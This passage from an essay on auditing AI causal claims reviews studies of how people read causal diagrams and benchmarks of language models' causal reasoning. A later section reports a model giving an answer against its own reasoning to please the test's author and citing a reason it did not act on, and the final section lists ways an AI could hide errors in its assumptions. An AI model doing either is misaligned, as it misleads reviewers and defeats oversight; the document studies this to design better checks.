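An earlier series of experiments, which Kleinberg and colleagues build on, suggests that much of the trouble comes from irrelevant detail. In those experiments, Americans recruited online answered questions about managing body weight. Each question described someone's situation, and participants picked the best of four suggestions. Some participants saw no diagram, some saw a full diagram adapted from a British government map of the causes of obesity, and some saw a small diagram with only the two to four variables relevant to the question.

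People with the small diagram chose the right answer 84% of the time. Those with the full diagram did so 68% of the time, the same as people with no diagram. The researchers then tried twelve other topics, including buying a house, mental health and giving to charity. The full diagrams for these each had 12 variables, as many as a typical diagram in a health journal, but only 12 to 16 arrows.

| Questions | People | No diagram | Full diagram | Full diagram, relevant part highlighted | Small diagram | Small diagram plus two variables |
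|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body weight | 263 | 68% | 68% | – | 84% | – |
| Twelve topics | 300 | 59% | 60% | – | 73% | – |
| Body weight | 253 | 65% | 62% | 76% | – | – |
| Twelve topics | 300 | 66% | 65% | 81% | – | – |
| Twelve topics | 400 | 54% | 59% | – | 75% | 63% |

Colouring the relevant part of the full diagram orange also helped, although on body weight the gain over having no diagram could have been due to chance. The highlighted diagram contained as much information as the plain one, so people's main difficulty seems to be working out which part to use. Adding just two variables and two arrows to the small diagrams distracted people enough to cut the share of right answers from 75% to 63%, although the researchers had expected the additions to help people rule out a wrong answer.

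In the last experiment, 800 people chose how much information to see before each of the twelve questions. They chose the small diagram 42% of the time, the slightly larger one 23%, no diagram 21% and the full diagram 14%. They were right 80% of the time with the small diagram, 77% with the slightly larger one, 70% with the full one and 65% with none. Some of these differences in accuracy may come from which people chose each option, rather than from the diagrams. People were most confident when they chose no diagram, and more confident people did slightly worse overall.

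It would be a mistake to conclude that small diagrams make people better at checking causal claims. The researchers defined the right answer as the one that best served the person's goal according to the diagram, so a higher score partly means that more people did what the diagram implied. If the diagram had been wrong, the small version would presumably have misled more of them. The researchers also knew the right answer when they decided what to cut. An AI that trimmed its coffee diagram in the same way, keeping only the path it wanted people to notice, would show them this:

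Coffee → Lung cancer

The diagram is clear and easy to use, but smoking has disappeared.

One of the body-weight questions shows how trimming a diagram can change people's advice. Daniel, who is overweight, likes to watch television and cook at weekends. He could skip the commercials, which include food advertisements, or add vegetables to his recipes. The small diagram was a chain from food advertisements to diet to weight. The vast majority of people recommended the vegetables when they had no diagram, but far fewer did with the small diagram, and many more recommended skipping the commercials. In such a chain, changing the diet directly is the surer way to affect weight. However, the researchers did not count either answer as wrong, because in a larger diagram an early cause may act by several routes.

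### What people bring to a diagram

Reviewers will already have beliefs about the subject of a diagram. Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues asked 337 Americans four questions about body weight, retirement savings and type 2 diabetes, and had them explain their answers. Participants were right 61.6% of the time with no extra information, 53.5% with a written causal explanation and 50.1% with a diagram of the same content. The researchers chose two of the questions because causal information had previously made people's answers worse, so the 11.5-percentage-point drop with the diagram is probably larger than it would be for everyday questions generally.

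In their explanations, people considered factors well beyond those in the diagram, including side effects, how hard a change would be to keep up, and what they would do themselves. One participant chose exercise because "we're overmedicating people". Two others based their choices on how hard they thought a healthy diet was, but disagreed about whether it was one of the easier options or the hardest. Among people who had a diagram, those who said they relied only on the information provided were more likely to be right.

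Adding personal beliefs may be a distraction in an everyday decision, but an audit depends on it, because a reviewer who uses only what is in the diagram cannot notice what is missing. One participant complained that a diagram about drinking and body weight was oversimplified, since many other things lead people to drink. A missing cause of drinking does not confound the relationship between drinking and weight if it is connected to weight only through drinking. The objection becomes serious if the missing cause also affects weight by another route, and a reviewer may need a prompt to ask about that.

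Reviewers' beliefs about their own knowledge can also mislead them. *Understanding the Impact of Metacognitive Ability on Decision-Making with Causal Diagrams* (Korshakova and Kleinberg, 2025) tested people on managing type 2 diabetes. People who knew more made better decisions, but those who thought they knew more made worse ones. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor reason to accept or reject an AI's diagram. The study also found that simpler diagrams helped people regardless of their prior knowledge.

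Asking people to explain what they know may reduce overconfidence, since people tend to think they understand how something works until they have to describe it step by step. In *Tell me something I don't know*, Kleinberg and Marsh (2020) asked some participants to explain how people develop diabetes and how treatment and lifestyle control it, and others only to list features of the disease. Among people without diabetes who made a list, 75% of answers were right without a diagram and 60% with one. Among those who wrote an explanation, 71% were right with or without a diagram.

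The exercise stopped the diagram from doing harm but did not make it useful. It also made no clear difference to people who had diabetes, perhaps because they held firmer beliefs, though there were only about a hundred of them. It still takes little enough effort to be worth trying with reviewers. Reviewers who write down how they think coffee might be linked to lung cancer before they see the AI's diagram will also have their own explanation to compare with it.

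### Would people notice a missing cause?

One experiment comes closer to an audit because it deliberately left causes out of some of its diagrams. In *Absence Makes the Trust in Causal Models Grow Stronger* (2022), Kleinberg, Alay and Marsh showed 150 Americans diagrams of eight familiar subjects, such as why hair turns grey. An earlier group had listed the causes they could think of for each subject. Some diagrams were complete, and others lacked the cause that the earlier group had mentioned most often (ageing, for grey hair) or least often (illness).

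On a scale from 0 to 6, participants' average trust was 4.27 for the complete diagrams and 3.95 for those missing the most expected cause. So people trust a diagram slightly less when an obvious cause is missing, which could help with the coffee claim. Most readers know that smoking causes lung cancer, so a lung cancer diagram without smoking should strike them as odd.

However, the reaction was only a small loss of trust. The researchers did not ask participants to name what was missing. When they later revealed the missing cause and asked why it might have been left out, participants blamed a gap in the designer's knowledge in only 29% of their answers, even when the cause was the most expected one. In about as many answers, they said the subject was too complex for anyone to know everything.

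Diagrams that left out the *least* expected cause got an average trust rating of 4.50, higher than the complete ones. This is a problem for the proposed requirement, because the confounders that most need declaring are the ones reviewers would not think of. An AI that included an obscure confounder might look slightly less trustworthy than one that left it out. For a claim about an industrial solvent and kidney disease, few reviewers would have any expectations about which causes the diagram should include.

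In a second experiment, the researchers removed one step from a chain of causes, and ratings hardly changed. Participants' most common explanation was that the rest of the diagram implied the missing step. Leaving out a step is often harmless in a causal diagram too, since an arrow can stand for a longer process. But people may be equally forgiving of a missing confounder, which is a more harmful omission, if they assume that the diagram covers it.

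Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that people do not always read a missing causal link as a claim that the link is false, which is what a missing arrow means in a causal diagram. They suggest that public health advice should include causes that people expect to see and explicitly mark them as having no effect. Their example is cold air, which many people believe gives them colds. An AI's declaration could do the same for arrows it has left out, so that reviewers don't have to infer the denial.

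### Using a diagram and finding its mistakes

These experiments tested how people use or rate a diagram. None asked participants to find an error in the arrows, but people auditing a diagram have to work out whether it is wrong. Someone could follow a small diagram perfectly and not know that one of its arrows points the wrong way.

A related skill is seeing that something else might explain a correlation. Mason (2013), in *Use of External Representations in Reasoning about Causality*, tested this directly. Participants saw a model with six variables and ten links, either as a diagram or as a list of sentences. In one version, the model was about soldiers returning from combat. It included these arrows:

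Psychological distress ← Injury → Early death

The diagram also had an arrow from distress to early death. Participants had to list every explanation it allowed for a correlation between the two. Distress might contribute to early death directly or, for instance, by leading people to smoke more. Injury might also cause both distress and early death, making it a confounder.

On average, people got about 30% of the marks on this question, and a diagram did not clearly help. Mason reports that they were especially poor at discovering the common cause. The diagram showed the confounder with an arrow to each of the two variables, and most of these people had been to college. This is probably the most discouraging result for the proposed requirement, because it suggests that naming a confounder in a diagram does not ensure that people understand how it affects the claim.

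Diagrams did help with simpler tasks, such as listing everything that affects a given variable, but mainly when the variables were letters. With a lettered diagram, people answered an average of 2.64 out of four questions fully correctly. With the diagram about soldiers, they averaged 1.54, which was no better than with sentences. This score was low partly because 18 of the 39 people with the soldiers' diagram answered a question about a variable's effects as if it asked about its causes. Mason had accidentally kept the questions in a fixed order, which may have encouraged this mistake.

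Small changes in how a diagram looks can make it much harder to read correctly. In Mason's second study, some diagrams had the word "affects" in the middle of each line instead of an arrowhead. People with those diagrams answered an average of 0.33 out of four questions correctly, compared with 2.61 for people with arrowheads. Most of their mistakes came from reading the links as running both ways. Moving the word to the end of the line and screening participants with a short test helped a lot, but some people who passed the test still made the same mistake, which would prevent a reviewer from telling a confounder from a mediator.

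There is more encouraging evidence that people can learn to look for other explanations. Researchers at a large university in the American Midwest gave psychology students a worked example about mathematics and pay. A study had found that 84% of workers in the best-paid jobs had taken advanced algebra at school, and 20 states had then made the course a requirement for graduating from high school. About two-thirds of the students found the study convincing. They then answered questions about what else could explain the figures and looked at three diagrams:

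Algebra → Good job

Good job → Algebra

Algebra ← Something else → Good job

More than three-quarters of the students accepted the last diagram as a possible explanation, whether or not they had believed the original claim. In a separate task, the students drew possible explanations for headlines such as "Smiling increases longevity". They drew an average of 1.7 kinds of explanation before the lesson and 2.4 both afterwards and a week later.

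The gains may be smaller than they look, since there was no comparison group and only 97 of the 240 students on the course completed all three sessions. The students had also studied statistics, so they were better prepared than most reviewers. Even so, nearly half rated correlational studies as supporting a causal claim immediately after the lesson, and 37% did a week later. But their response to the three diagrams suggests that people can recognise a possible common cause when someone draws it for them, even if they would not have thought of it themselves.

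An AI's diagram might also make people too willing to accept its claim. A diagram protects them only if they check it, and few will check dozens of arrows. Those who don't may take the diagram itself as a sign of careful work. People are more likely to consider a single, easier question, such as whether people usually take up smoking before coffee, which bears directly on whether coffee causes cancer.

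### Patients and the public as co-authors

Members of the public can also help draw the diagram. Ellison and Rhoma (2025), in *Directed acyclic graphs as conceptual and analytical tools*, say that people with little technical expertise can draw causal diagrams, though somewhat imperfectly, because the rules are simple. They add that the order of events is often enough to show where an arrow could go. They also warn that this ease can tempt people to skip the hard work of identifying what they are unsure about.

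*Reflection on modern methods* describes a workshop on online medical consultations in which 20 participants, three of them patients, tried using a causal diagram. The organisers sent out an introduction to causal diagrams beforehand but did not expect anyone to learn the mathematics. They split the participants into three groups of mixed expertise, each with a facilitator.

One group considered whether consulting a doctor online affects how much patients use hospital services. The research team separately drew a diagram of the same question from published studies. Between them, the two diagrams had 15 confounders:

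| Who identified them | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 7 | Age, income, health condition |
| Research team only | 6 | Gender, reason for contacting the doctor, waiting time |
| Workshop group only | 2 | Level of English, digital literacy |

The group missed six confounders that a literature search found, but it named two that the research team had missed, difficulty with English and difficulty with computers. Both seem obvious in hindsight, since people with either difficulty are less likely to write to their doctor online. The groups included both patients and professionals, so it is unclear which of them thought of these two.

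The two additions both concern who ends up using the service, which people can know from experience. A confounder has to affect the supposed cause as well as the outcome, and non-experts may know a lot about what affects the cause even when they know nothing about what affects the outcome. Workers at a factory that uses a solvent might have no idea what damages kidneys, but they could say that the oldest employees do most of the cleaning with it. Age could then be a confounder. If an AI's claim concerns a particular job, place or treatment, at least some of the reviewers should know it first-hand.

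The main problem was a lack of time. The workshop lasted two and a half hours, with only two half-hour sessions for drawing. The organisers had planned to join every pair of variables and ask participants which arrows they could remove. Discussion of confounders took up the time instead, so the research team finished the arrows afterwards and emailed the diagrams to participants. As a result, participants spent little time discussing the missing arrows, which are the strongest assumptions in the diagram. An AI could at least draw the diagram in advance, leaving participants more time to debate it.

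### A format for reviewers

The evidence favours showing reviewers one small diagram at a time, with a single question in plain language. Each diagram should be built around a possible flaw in the claim. A diagram built around the claim itself, like the small ones in the decision experiments, could leave out a confounder.

The workshop's organisers used questions that would suit this purpose. To test a missing arrow, they suggest asking how confident someone is that the two variables "are not causally related". They also suggest asking whether anyone can think of other common causes. For the coffee claim, a reviewer might see the following prompts, where a crossed-out arrow marks an effect the AI denies.

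| Doubt | Small diagram | Question for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Missing confounder | Coffee ← ? → Lung cancer | What might lead people to drink more coffee and also give them lung cancer? |
| Direction of an arrow | Smoking → Coffee | Do people usually start smoking before they start drinking coffee? |
| Missing arrow | Dusty work ↛ Coffee | The AI assumes that working in dust does not affect how much coffee people drink. Is that believable? |
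| Selection on a collider | Coffee → In the study ← Lung cancer | Could drinking coffee and having lung cancer both have affected who was in the study? |

Reviewers should answer the first question before they see any of the AI's confounders, because otherwise they may look only for problems with the listed variables. The AI should then show them its confounders, since Mason's participants found common causes so hard to spot. The prompt should also include the confounder's effect, as in "If smokers drink more coffee, coffee drinkers will get more lung cancer even if coffee is harmless."

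The arrows should have ordinary arrowheads, and the full diagram should be available with the relevant part highlighted, so that reviewers can see what the small diagram leaves out. The AI should not decide alone which arrows are doubtful, because it could ask reviewers only about the safe ones. Software could reverse or remove each arrow in turn, add each missing one, and flag the changes that alter the adjustment set. This check would not find missing variables, so the open-ended question about confounders is still needed.

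The form must also let reviewers answer "I don't know". For the solvent claim, that may be the honest answer to most of the prompts. It should count as an unresolved doubt that the AI has to address with evidence, because if it counted as approval, the least informed reviewers would be the easiest to satisfy.

Testing this format would require diagrams with planted errors, such as a missing confounder, a reversed arrow or adjustment for a collider. Reviewers would judge both these and sound diagrams without knowing which were which, and a comparison group would see the same claims with no diagram. Researchers should count the sound diagrams that people reject as well as the errors they miss, because a format that led people to object to everything would also catch every planted error. For example, someone who believes that cold air causes colds might object to a sound diagram for leaving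 it out.

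## How well do language models build and reason over causal graphs?

An AI needs four skills to produce a sound declaration. It has to extract causal relationships from a text, such as a paper reporting that smokers drink more coffee. It has to propose an arrow from general knowledge when no text supplies one. It then has to work out what the diagram implies, including which variables to adjust for. It also has to say so when the diagram and the data do not support an answer.

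*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested twelve AI systems on all of these skills except proposing arrows. For each of 953 fictional scenes, a program picked a causal diagram and simulated data from it, and a language model wrote a short story to match. The diagram gives every question an exact answer, which is sometimes that the effect cannot be determined. The systems could not have memorised the scenes, and they could run code on the data. Each system took two exams, three times each. The "realistic" exam had 100 tasks, with a mix of problems based on real studies, and the harder exam had 200 tasks.

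### Reading a diagram out of a story

The systems almost always recovered the diagram from the story. Leban and colleagues counted three failures in 612 attempts, across all systems and runs, at the 17 tasks that asked for the diagram itself. But their instructions for writing the stories required every arrow to be explicit and ruled out any others, and published studies rarely spell out causal links so fully.

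Models make more mistakes when the text is less explicit. Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026), in *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*, tested older and smaller models on descriptions of published networks. The models' graphs were exactly right 83% of the time when the text named each arrow, but only 34% of the time when it was a natural narrative with irrelevant details. Newer models would probably do better, but the near-perfect scores on Leban and colleagues' stories do not show how well these models would read an ordinary medical paper.

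### Claiming an effect that the diagram does not support

The systems differed much more in judging whether a diagram supports an answer. Leban and colleagues' pass rate covers the 34 questions on the realistic exam and 97 on the hard one that have a single right answer, such as "yes", "negative" or "cannot be determined". A system fails a question if it gives an answer when the diagram leaves the question open, or if it declines to answer when the diagram provides enough information. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate on both exams, and Gemma 4 26B, a small Google model, had the lowest.

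The table splits the pass rates of six systems into two scores. "Answers" is the share of answerable questions a system got right, counting only those it answered. "Abstention" is the share of questions on which it correctly decided whether to answer, counting only unanswerable questions and answerable ones it declined.

| System | Realistic: pass rate | Answers | Abstention | Hard: pass rate | Answers | Abstention |
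|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 96.3% | 95.8% | 90.4% | 77.9% | 99.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% | 100% | 60.4% | 65.2% | 78.5% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 88.9% | 72.5% | 69.0% | 63.5% | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.5% | 98.0% | 48.0% | 83.9% | 85.1% | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 82.5% | 52.1% | 85.4% | 87.1% | 84.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59.2% | 88.5% | 29.1% | 47.4% | 69.5% | 35.2% |

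On the realistic exam, several systems answered nearly every answerable question correctly but abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones. That exam had only 16 unanswerable questions, so the percentages are rough. The hard exam had 56, and abstention scores ranged from 35% to 99%.

Claude Fable 5.1's score on the realistic exam understates its ability because its provider's safety system refused some tasks, and Leban and colleagues counted refusals as failures. For the hard exam, they left out scenes that had triggered a refusal in a trial run, and Claude Fable 5.1 had the second-highest pass rate.

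Claiming that an effect could be determined when it could not was the most common reasoning error, accounting for 59% of the total. One of the stories shows how it happens. Farmers in a dry region receive a subsidy that encourages them to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. The permeability of the soil affects both irrigation and erosion, but nobody has measured it:

Subsidy → Irrigation → Erosion

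Irrigation ← Soil permeability → Erosion

No adjustment set can block the path through permeability. The subsidy is an instrument, meaning that it influences irrigation, affects erosion only through irrigation, and shares no causes with erosion. Researchers can use it to estimate the effect of irrigation among farmers who irrigate only because of the subsidy, provided that the subsidy discourages no one from irrigating. But the question concerned the average effect across all the farms, including those that would irrigate without the subsidy and those that would not irrigate even with it.

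Seven of the twelve systems answered in all three runs that this average effect could be determined. Only GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right in every run. Leban and colleagues examined the written reasoning of six systems and found that all six had drawn the right diagram and recognised that no adjustment set existed. Claude Opus 4.8 then reached the wrong answer by assuming that the causes of erosion have additive effects, which is not stated in the story.

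A declaration would make this kind of error easier to spot. The AI would have to state whether it was estimating the effect for all the farms or only for those that responded to the subsidy, and list additive effects as an identification assumption. A reviewer could then ask what supports that assumption.

The systems also made the opposite mistake, mostly on diagrams where an effect can be determined despite an unmeasured confounder. Fisher's explanation of lung cancer can illustrate this. Suppose smoking causes cancer only by depositing tar in the lungs, and the inherited constitution affects smoking and cancer but not tar:

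Smoking → Tar → Lung cancer

Smoking ← Inherited constitution → Lung cancer

Nothing confounds the effect of smoking on tar, so researchers could estimate that first. They could then estimate the effect of tar on cancer, adjusting for smoking to block the path through the constitution. Combining the two estimates gives the effect of smoking on cancer without any data on the constitution. This method is called front-door adjustment. The average pass rate on the hard exam's 30 front-door tasks was 41%. Systems often failed because they noticed the hidden common cause and gave up. An AI that abstained whenever it saw an unmeasured confounder would look careful but would reject some sound claims.

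The abstention scores depend on a strict standard. A system fails if it responds to an unanswerable question by giving a range of possible effects, or by adding an assumption and calculating the effect from it. In a real dispute, either could be a good answer if the AI said what it was doing.

Some systems also gave different answers to the same question in different runs. Five questions on the realistic exam were about identifying an effect that could not be determined. Qwen 3.6 35B, a small open-weight model, answered each of them correctly in at least one of three runs, but answered only one correctly every time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered four correctly at least once, but answered none correctly every time. Asking an AI for the same declaration more than once is therefore a simple way to find unstable claims. GPT-6 Astra answered all five correctly in every run, so this check may reveal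 less about the best systems.

The length of an analysis is a poor guide to its quality. On the hard exam, a typical attempt that wrongly claimed an effect used about 116,000 tokens (the units of text that language models process), while one that correctly abstained used 26,000. In the wrong attempts, the systems had often built an entire statistical analysis to estimate something that could not be determined from the data.

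The systems were also overconfident about their numbers. About 95% of intervals labelled "95%" should contain the true value, but only 39% of the systems' intervals for causal effects did. Most of the intervals that missed were in about the right place but too narrow. Reviewers should therefore be wary of a narrow range even when the diagram behind it is sound.

### Specifying a real study

Invented stories omit much of what makes real research difficult. For *CausalReasoningBenchmark*, Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis (2026) assembled 174 questions about 139 datasets from published political science research and three textbooks. For each question, a model had to name the research strategy, the estimand, the supposed cause, the outcome and the variables to adjust for, and then estimate the effect. This task resembles a declaration, except that the model did not have to draw a diagram. They tested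 GPT-5.3, which is older than GPT-6 Astra.

| Part of the specification | Correct |
|---|---|
| Outcome | 96.0% |
| No harmful adjustment variables included | 94.3% |
| Supposed cause | 87.4% |
| Broad research strategy | 81.0% |
| All necessary adjustment variables included | 75.9% |
| Estimand | 74.7% |
| Everything | 37.9% |

GPT-5.3 made mistakes in 108 of its specifications. It left out variables that the analysis needed in 42 of them and included harmful variables in only ten. When asked how parliamentary gender quotas affect public health spending, for example, it adjusted for nothing, although the reference answer lists five country characteristics, including trade. These omissions are a bad sign for declarations because reviewers find it harder to notice a missing variable than to question one that is included.

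In another 24 cases, GPT-5.3 treated an observational study as a randomised trial. All 24 came from textbook data on how specialist home visits affect children's development. The description listed 25 background variables and did not mention random assignment. Sawarni and colleagues suspect that the word "assignment" in the question misled the model. Because it treated the study as a trial, the model adjusted for none of the 25 variables. A reviewer with no statistical training could have caught this by checking whether the description mentioned randomisation.

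Some of the other errors are less serious. A regression discontinuity design compares cases just above and just below a cut-off, such as candidates who barely won or barely lost an election. In 28 questions about these designs, the model labelled the estimand a "local" average effect, while the label in the reference answer was "conditional". Researchers often use "local" for an effect at a cut-off, so this may be mainly a disagreement over labels. But even if those 28 answers had no other faults, accepting them would raise the share of fully correct specifications only to 54%. Sawarni and colleagues also allow only one correct answer per question, although some studies could be analysed in more than one defensible way.

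The estimates were much better than the specifications. GPT-5.3's estimate fell within the reference answer's confidence interval in 83% of cases, and it showed a clear effect in the wrong direction in only two cases. Someone who checked only the final numbers would have missed most of the specification errors. A faulty declaration also doesn't prove that the conclusion is false.

### Drawing arrows from general knowledge

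In a real dispute, the AI will have to supply some of the arrows itself, from what it learned in training, because it won't be given a story that lists them all.

*Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (Kıcıman and colleagues, 2024) reports some early success in getting models to identify causes from little more than the names of the variables. Zečević and colleagues (2023) suspected that such models were "causal parrots", repeating causal statements from their training data. Jin and colleagues built two tests that made memory less useful. CLadder (2023) uses questions about artificial graphs, and Corr2Cause (2024) tests whether models can tell which causal conclusions follow from a set of correlations. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models of the time could not reliably work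 out causal relationships in these tests.

Srivastava and colleagues also found that models such as GPT-4 had memorised some of the graphs that researchers commonly used for testing. One is the Asia graph, a small network from the 1980s about lung disease, which includes an arrow from smoking to lung cancer. A model could reproduce every arrow when given only the graph's name and variables.

They then compared performance on this graph and on a newer one about Alzheimer's disease, which researchers had built from the views of five experts. They used an F1 score, which is 1 if a model draws all the right arrows and no wrong ones. The score was 0.93 on the Asia graph but 0.54 on the Alzheimer's graph. Combining the model's graph with a statistical analysis of data raised the Alzheimer's score to 0.67.

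The five experts also disagreed with one another, and the Alzheimer's graph contains every arrow that at least two of them supported. The score of 0.54 therefore measures the model's agreement with a compromise, which a single expert might not have matched perfectly either.

A later study, *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues, 2026), shows what kinds of mistakes models make. The researchers asked twelve open-weight models whether one variable directly causes another, for every pair of variables in six published graphs and in both directions. They worded the question five ways, which brought the total to about 2.5 million queries. The table gives average results for the five largest models on four of the graphs.

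| Graph | Models' arrows that were in the published graph | Published arrows that the models found |
|---|---|---|
| Lung disease (a version of Asia) | 61% | 83% |
| COVID-19 | 41% | 55% |
| Liver disease | 9% | 59% |
| Nerve and muscle disorders | 2% | 48% |

The models drew far too many arrows. They often treated an indirect cause as a direct one, as if exposure to a virus could make a test positive without an infection. They wrongly claimed a direct effect for 40% of the pairs that the published graph connected only indirectly, compared with 28% of pairs with no causal path in that direction. An extra arrow that skips a step often does little harm beyond making the declaration harder to test.

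Reversed arrows are more serious, because they can turn a confounder into a mediator. When the published graph had an arrow from B to A, the models said that A directly causes B in 36% of cases. In 85% of these errors, they rated their certainty at 80 or more out of 100. Such ratings would not help a reviewer decide which arrows to question.

Missing arrows are a more serious problem in a declared diagram than surplus ones, because omitting an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one. Kumar and colleagues mostly emphasize the surplus arrows, but on the COVID-19 graph the larger models drew too many arrows and still missed 45% of the published ones, including important ones.

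Consistency across differently worded questions was a somewhat better guide to which arrows were correct than the models' own confidence. When Kumar and colleagues kept only the arrows that a model gave under at least four of the five wordings, the larger models' graphs had 45% fewer arrows. The share that matched the published graphs rose from 25% to 33%, so about two-thirds of the remaining arrows still didn't match.

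These were small and medium-sized models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, and the most capable systems would probably do better. Some of the "wrong" arrows may also be plausible effects that were deliberately left out of the published graphs. Even so, five of the twelve models showed signs of having been trained on the lung disease graph, and none did for the other five graphs. A model's success with smoking and lung cancer is therefore weak evidence that it can draw a diagram about an industrial solvent and kidney disease, a subject that fewer people have written about and on which a reviewer would need more help.

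Counting correct arrows can also hide an error that changes the causal conclusion. The typical published diagram that Tennant and colleagues examined had 29 arrows. If an AI reproduced such a diagram but left out one arrow, its F1 score would be 0.98. But if the missing arrow ran from smoking to coffee, coffee would appear to cause lung cancer. A comparison between an AI's diagram and an expert's should therefore also check whether both lead to the same adjustment set.

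### Leaving the calculation to software

Once a diagram exists, an AI does not need to work out its consequences by itself. Vaidya and colleagues show why asking a model repeatedly and taking the most common answer can produce a wrong answer. Suppose a diagram has four valid adjustment sets, and a model picks each of them 15% of the time and the same invalid set the other 40%. Any single answer has a 60% chance of being valid. But the invalid set is the most common answer, so asking more times makes it more likely to be chosen.

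A program that checks each answer against the diagram avoids this problem. If eight attempts were independent, the chance of getting at least one valid answer would be 1 − 0.4⁸, or more than 99.9%, and the program would only have to recognise it. Models tend to repeat their mistakes, so the gains are smaller in practice. In one comparison, Vaidya and colleagues had older models choose variables to satisfy a causal rule, on problems with several valid answers. The most common answer from eight attempts was right about 31% of the time, and the answer chosen with their checker was right 42% of the time. Using another language model to choose, even one with 72 billion parameters, was no better than taking the most common answer.

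The checker and the grading used the same rule in that test, so some improvement was expected. A more informative result came from a version of the checker that confirmed only that each answer had the right format and referred to the right graph and question. It chose correctly only 23.5% of the time, worse than voting. A declaration with every item filled in and a diagram without loops meets roughly the same standard. This shows that the AI can follow the form and lets software process the result, but it is not a reason to believe the claim.

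When a model can reliably extract one graph from a text, Vaidya and colleagues recommend giving that graph to a program that solves the problem exactly. On texts that clearly stated the arrows or mechanisms, this method was right 93% to 97% of the time, compared with 82% to 84% for checking the model's own answers one by one. The two methods did about equally well on natural narratives. A declaration already contains an explicit graph, so there is little reason to let the AI choose the adjustment set unaided.

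Software can also check whether an effect can be determined. Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl published a complete procedure for this in 2008. Given a diagram, it either finds a formula for calculating the effect from observable data or shows that no such formula exists without further assumptions. Leban and colleagues used programs of this kind, called DoWhy and y0, to grade their exams. The systems almost always drew the diagram correctly, so a program could have used it to catch their most common reasoning error.

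Reviewers would need to choose the right program. DAGitty can report that no valid adjustment set exists, as it would for the diagram with tar in the lungs, even though front-door adjustment might still work. A reviewer who concluded from that message that the effect could not be estimated would make the same mistake as the systems that abstained too readily.

Having a program do the calculation removes one source of error and lets reviewers concentrate on the arrows, but it can't make up for a bad diagram.

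### Does the diagram have to be the model's real reason?

A diagram can support a claim even if the AI reached the claim in some other way. Leban and colleagues' records contain clear cases where an AI's answer did not follow from its own reasoning about the diagram. On the irrigation question, Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, worked out that the subsidy might not reveal the average effect across all farms. It then gave the opposite answer because it guessed that the test's author expected it.

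In a smaller experiment, the same model was given two front-door problems with data of varying quality. It estimated the effects when the measurements were clean or slightly noisy. When they were very noisy, it wrote code to estimate the effects but declined to answer, arguing that the diagram did not allow them to be determined. The diagram had not changed, so it cannot have been the real reason the model declined.

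The wording of a story can also affect a model's answers. Leban and colleagues took ten problems and wrote four stories for each, keeping the diagram and the numbers the same. Kimi K2.6's results were nearly identical across the four stories for nine of the ten problems, and Qwen 3.6 35B's were for seven. For one problem, Qwen correctly answered in three of the stories that the effect could not be determined, but changed its answer in the fourth, where rain gauges and satellites gave imperfect measurements of rainfall. That story resembled a setting where a more advanced method sometimes works, but it did not supply the assumptions the method needs.

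Requiring a model to draw its diagram before it answers would not guarantee that the answer depends on the diagram. Causal-Audit follows that order, but it leaves the answer to the model whenever the causal chains are weak or conflict.

How the AI arrived at its diagram matters little for the parts of a declaration that reviewers can check. The validity of a mathematical proof doesn't depend on how its author came up with it. Similarly, if the arrows are right and the claim follows from them, the data support the claim even if the AI drew the diagram afterwards to justify a guess.

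The AI's real reasons matter more for the parts of the diagram that reviewers can't check. Someone who knows nothing about solvents has to take some arrows on trust, which is reasonable only if the AI drew them because the evidence supported them. If it drew them to reach a conclusion it had already chosen, they are only as credible as the sources it can cite.

Reviewers can partly test whether an AI uses its diagram by changing the diagram. They could tell the AI to suppose that coffee leads people to smoke, and ask what the same data would then imply. The estimated risk ratio for coffee should change from 1 to 2.93. If the AI still finds no effect, its conclusion does not depend on the arrows it declared. A correct answer shows that the AI can reason from a diagram when asked, but not that it did so when it first made the claim.

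## Can a capable arguer hide an error in the choice of assumptions?

An AI can choose its conclusion first and still submit a complete declaration. If the adjustment set follows from the arrows and the analysis uses that set, software will find nothing wrong. Any error will then be in an assumption that only outside knowledge can test. The main objection to the requirement is that it moves the error into the assumptions without making it easier to find.

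### Six places to hide an error

Each row of the table gives one way for a tidy declaration to be wrong, and a question that would expose it.

| Hiding place | Example | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted common cause | A diagram about a solvent and kidney disease leaves out age, although the oldest workers do most of the cleaning | How else do people who use the solvent differ from people who don't? |
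| Reversed arrow | The AI draws Coffee → Smoking, so smoking becomes a mediator and the analysis ignores it | Which habit came first, and how does the AI know? |
| Collider presented as a confounder | The AI adjusts for sick leave, although the solvent and kidney disease both make people take it | Could the supposed cause and the outcome each have affected this variable? |
| Variable too coarse | "Smoker: yes or no" puts one cigarette a day together with forty | Do people in the same category still differ in ways that matter? |
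| Poor measure | A study asks people about their coffee drinking only after they learn that they have cancer | How and when did the researchers record this, and whom would they get wrong? |
| Estimand that differs from the headline | The headline is about lung cancer, but the estimand is coffee's effect on a marker of inflammation | Do the change, the people and the outcome match the headline? |

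The mismatched estimand is the easiest to catch, because a reviewer only has to compare two sentences. Coarse variables and poor measures are harder to catch because a diagram doesn't show them. A node labeled "Smoking" looks the same whether the researchers counted cigarettes for twenty years or asked a single yes-or-no question.

A coarse variable can do a lot of damage. Suppose half of the 1,000 smokers in the coffee example smoke heavily and have a 15% risk of lung cancer, while the other half smoke lightly and have a 5% risk. Coffee still has no effect, but 480 of the 500 heavy smokers drink it, compared with 320 of the 500 light smokers. The risks among smokers are then:

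Coffee drinkers: (480 × 15% + 320 × 5%) ÷ 800 = 11%

Abstainers: (20 × 15% + 180 × 5%) ÷ 200 = 6%

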